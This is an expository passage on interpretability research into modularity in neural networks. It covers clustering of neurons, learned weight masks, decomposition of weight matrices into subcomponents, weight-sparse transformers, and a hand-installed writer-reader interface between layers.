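The researchers put two narrow MNIST digits side by side in each image. In one dataset the digits were different and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. The sum requires the network to recognise each digit separately, so it should encourage two separate groups of neurons. Networks trained on the sum had n-cut scores that were further below those of their shuffled versions, but in absolute terms the scores were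 no lower than those of networks trained on matching digits.

Suppose the ideal network for the sum has one group of neurons for the left digit, one for the right, and a later part that adds the results. Clustering might find the two parallel groups, but it would not show whether each group passes on a digit or something less tidy, such as a collection of strokes. We need to know this to identify an interface.

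The comparison with shuffled weights can't detect a boundary between early and late layers. Shuffling the weights within a layer preserves their total strength, so it doesn't change the score of a split between whole layers. In the four-neuron graph, that split scores 2 in every arrangement. If a trained network scores better than its shuffled versions, the reason must be how its neurons divide within layers. The weights at an interface can also be strong, in which case this method tends to group the neurons that write a value with those that read it, as clustering by co-activation does.

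In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examined what such groups do. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if removing it reduced the network's accuracy, and as coherent if its neurons responded to the same features of the input.

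Clustering produced unusually important groups of neurons more often than chance would predict, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, though not with respect to image class. The weights therefore contain some information about which neurons work together, and clustering could help a researcher decide where to look first.

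### Learning the same addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) directly measured which weights a task needs, because this can't be determined from the strength of the connections. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask on a single subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights, so that it would keep only the weights the subtask needs.

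In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each addition had its own inputs and outputs. The researchers presented one pair at a time, so the network could have used the same weights for both. These are the results for an ordinary feedforward network.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
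| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Random guessing among the 100 possible answers would be right 1% of the time. The network could still do the second addition without the weights it needed for the first, so it had learned addition twice. An LSTM, which processes its input over several time steps, also learned addition twice. When a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the data enters and leaves the network than on how similar the operations are.

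They suggest that routing data is hard for networks. To use one adder for both pairs, a network must move c and d to where it adds a and b, in the same format. But it can move data only through weights, which usually change the format too. Zhang and colleagues' two-step questions had a similar problem, since the layers that stored the second fact could not read the bridge entity in the form it had by then.

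Shared weights and attention don't guarantee reuse in a transformer, though they should make routing easier. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained masks, which remove some of the weights, on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. The remaining weights did much worse on combinations with "jump", even though "jump" follows the same rules as the other verbs. The networks seem to have used some weights only for particular combinations.

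### Splitting the weight matrices

Masks on single weights have the same limitation as labels on single neurons, because a mechanism may be spread over many weights that also serve other mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore split each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, which they call subcomponents. When the matrix W receives a vector x, its output is approximately

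Wx ≈ (v_1·x) u_1 + (v_2·x) u_2 + … + (v_n·x) u_n

Each subcomponent reads the input x along one direction, v_c, and writes its output along one direction, u_c. If v_c·x is 3, the output is 3u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms whose directions overlap.

A matrix can be split this way in endless ways, so the choice depends on the training objective. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent's importance is g, then multiplying its output by any number m between g and 1 should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. An important subcomponent has to stay on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. The objective has five terms:

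1. The predictions should stay the same when the multipliers are random.
2. They should also stay the same when an adversary uses gradient ascent to choose the most damaging multipliers.
3. As few subcomponents as possible should be important at each token.
4. An extra penalty applies to subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms.
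5. The part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out should be small.

The adversary is meant to catch subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a simpler test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so this method has to treat both as important.

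Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token. This number did not grow when the researchers allowed more subcomponents, whereas larger transcoders split their features more finely. The method also works on attention, which the attribution graphs in the previous section left unexplained. One subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and another to the word "it", and together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it". Most attention subcomponents have weights in several heads.

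The decomposition still only roughly reproduces the original model. When the researchers multiplied each subcomponent by its importance, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 9% of its training. The predictions were moderately robust to an adversary with 20 optimisation steps, but not to one with 160 or more.

### Six subcomponents or 150

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues ran two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction. In one, the chosen subcomponents only had to produce "her" with all the others switched off. In the other, they had to produce it even when an adversary partly switched on the rest.

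| Prompt and prediction | Subcomponents, simple search | Subcomponents, adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost": "her" | 6 | 150 |
| "< u , v": ">" | 14 | 158 |

The small circuit for "her" is easy to understand. Four of its six subcomponents carry information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost", mainly through attention in layer 3. The other two detect the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that might follow it. Removing one of the layer-3 subcomponents from the full model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his".

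With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the full model's. But an adversary that controlled the other subcomponents could reduce it to below 0.0005. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small circuit can produce the answer but leaves out what suppresses the alternatives. They expect the same problem wherever researchers choose a subnetwork with masks but no adversary, which would include the masks used by Csordás and colleagues. This criticism applies less to the double-addition result, which relies on the second addition still working after the researchers removed the weights for the first.

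The bracket circuit contains a possible intermediate value. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket to later tokens, which helps trigger layer 2's search for that bracket. Removing the output of layer 2's attention at "v" reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 but raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still assigned probability to a closing bracket, but mostly to the wrong kind. Layer 2 therefore seems to supply the type of bracket separately from the fact that one is open. The researchers did not swap in the type from another prompt, which would have been a more direct test.

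Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict standard with an extreme example. For every text in the training data, one could invent a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that text, and call all the others unimportant. Each explanation would look perfect with the other components off, but together they would be only a lookup table. If unimportant components can be switched on in any combination without harming the model's output, explanations of different behaviours can be combined. For example, the subcomponents for pronouns and brackets could all be on together, and the model would still get both right. The string-editing circuits in Mondorf and colleagues' experiments failed this kind of test, since adding the swapping circuit badly damaged the reversing one.

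The standard can also be too strict. Unrelated circuits still interact slightly because their directions overlap in the residual stream. This interference is normally too weak to matter, but an adversary could change the answer by choosing hundreds of unrelated subcomponents whose small effects all push the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fully settle how much robustness to require, but suggest that it should cover the changes a researcher might realistically make. The 150 subcomponents may therefore include some that matter only under attack, although the smaller set of six leaves out some that matter normally.

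### Why ordinary training may not favour modules

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon argued that modular networks evolve when the goal keeps changing but the subgoals stay the same. Suppose a network must sometimes detect whether two pairs of objects both match, and at other times whether at least one pair does. If it has a separate part for each pair, it only needs to change how it combines their results, whereas a network without separate parts might have to change almost everywhere.

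The other condition is a penalty on connections, which Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed in 2013. Filan and colleagues pruned their networks partly because such a penalty plausibly leads to modularity in biology. Ordinary training doesn't strongly meet either condition. The objective stays fixed, though the variety of text that a language model has to predict may have some of the same effect as changing goals. There is also little or no penalty for an extra connection if it reduces the error.

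One remedy is to reward separation directly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into groups and define clusterability as

C = (sum of W_ij² within groups) / (sum of all W_ij²)

In the four-neuron graph, the best split gives C = (16 + 16)/(16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 0.94. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 reached only about 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5. The researchers then trained networks to minimise the usual error minus λC, where λ sets how strongly a high C is rewarded. They fixed the groups in advance as equal blocks of neurons, which training had to make independent. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no weights between its groups.

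This separation did not make the groups' functions clearer. On CIFAR-10, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in ordinary networks also specialised in particular classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually could not make the right prediction by itself, with or without the extra reward. The method made circuits smaller on CIFAR-10, so it may save some work for a researcher who already has a behaviour to trace. But like the normalised cut, it separates groups that run in parallel and doesn't encourage the network to pass a compact value from one step to the next.

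### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited connections much more strictly. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many places.

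The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well with every other node fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It needs 12 nodes and 9 connections:

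1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

This interface is about as simple as possible. One number indicates where the mark is, another indicates which kind it is, and a single head reads both. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model. This circuit uses only nine of them, so other computations may use the same values.

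A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one entry of the residual stream. A head in layer 4 checks whether that value is above a threshold.

Since the value is an average and not a count, the model should make predictable mistakes. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and its errors followed the value in that entry. An extra open bracket in an earlier comment also made it add a second closing bracket to a flat list. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size because they came true in the full model, not just the pruned one.

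Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights are more capable and have simpler circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore proposes either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding a more efficient way to train interpretable models.

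In a first attempt at extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back, before every attention layer and every MLP. Training also required the two models to work as hybrids, with one taking over from the other partway through the computation. They then changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the value representing whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

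The result suggests that the ordinary model also represents the type of mark in a form that later layers can use. It doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit, because the researchers trained the bridges to make the hybrids work. The translation might produce the right output through a pathway the ordinary model doesn't normally use, as some trained directions did in GPT-2.

### Choosing the direction by hand

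A sparse model has to learn its interfaces from the start, but a researcher can also add one to a finished model. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a writer and a reader installed by hand in a 12-layer model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. The writer, a head in layer 8, marks each "did" with a random direction, and the reader, a neuron in layer 10, responds by raising the score of "good". Because the researcher installed both, they know exactly what the intermediate value is and where it travels.

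Choosing the direction is the easy part, because the model's activations vary mainly within about 175 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the middle and late layers use roughly the same ones. About 48% of a random direction's length lies within these dimensions, but this overlap does little harm.

Setting the neuron's input weights is harder. Other layers respond to the mark before the neuron reads it, so what arrives is not exactly what the head wrote. The solution is to run the model with and without the mark and take the average difference in the neuron's input:

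r = mean input with the mark − mean input without it

The neuron uses r as its input weights, with a threshold that keeps it off elsewhere. Where the head was active, "good" rose from 920th to 3rd in the model's ranking of next tokens. At other positions it hardly moved, going from 1,751st to 1,816th. The edit increased the model's loss on new text by 0.111, from about 3.17. In tests of the same design, accuracy depended heavily on how many positions were averaged, but not on whether the direction came from the model's own representations or was chosen at random.

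A further test tried the writer and the reader separately, then together. Writing a direction at layer 8 without a reader raised an unrelated target token by a factor of only 1.1, and adding the reader without the direction had no effect. Using both raised the token by a factor of 3.5, so the reader depends on the direction, as expected if the direction is an interface. This shows that a transformer can carry a private value between two layers, but not that training tends to produce such values.

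The same method can also supply an input to a neuron that the model learned on its own. One layer-10 neuron raises the score of "around". Writing along that neuron's input direction at layer 8 moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the neuron's output removed, the same edit moved it only from rank 981 to rank 869, so about 90% of the effect passed through the neuron. Across 12 neurons, the share was 86%, compared with 55% when the direction came from the neurons' recorded activity instead of their weights.
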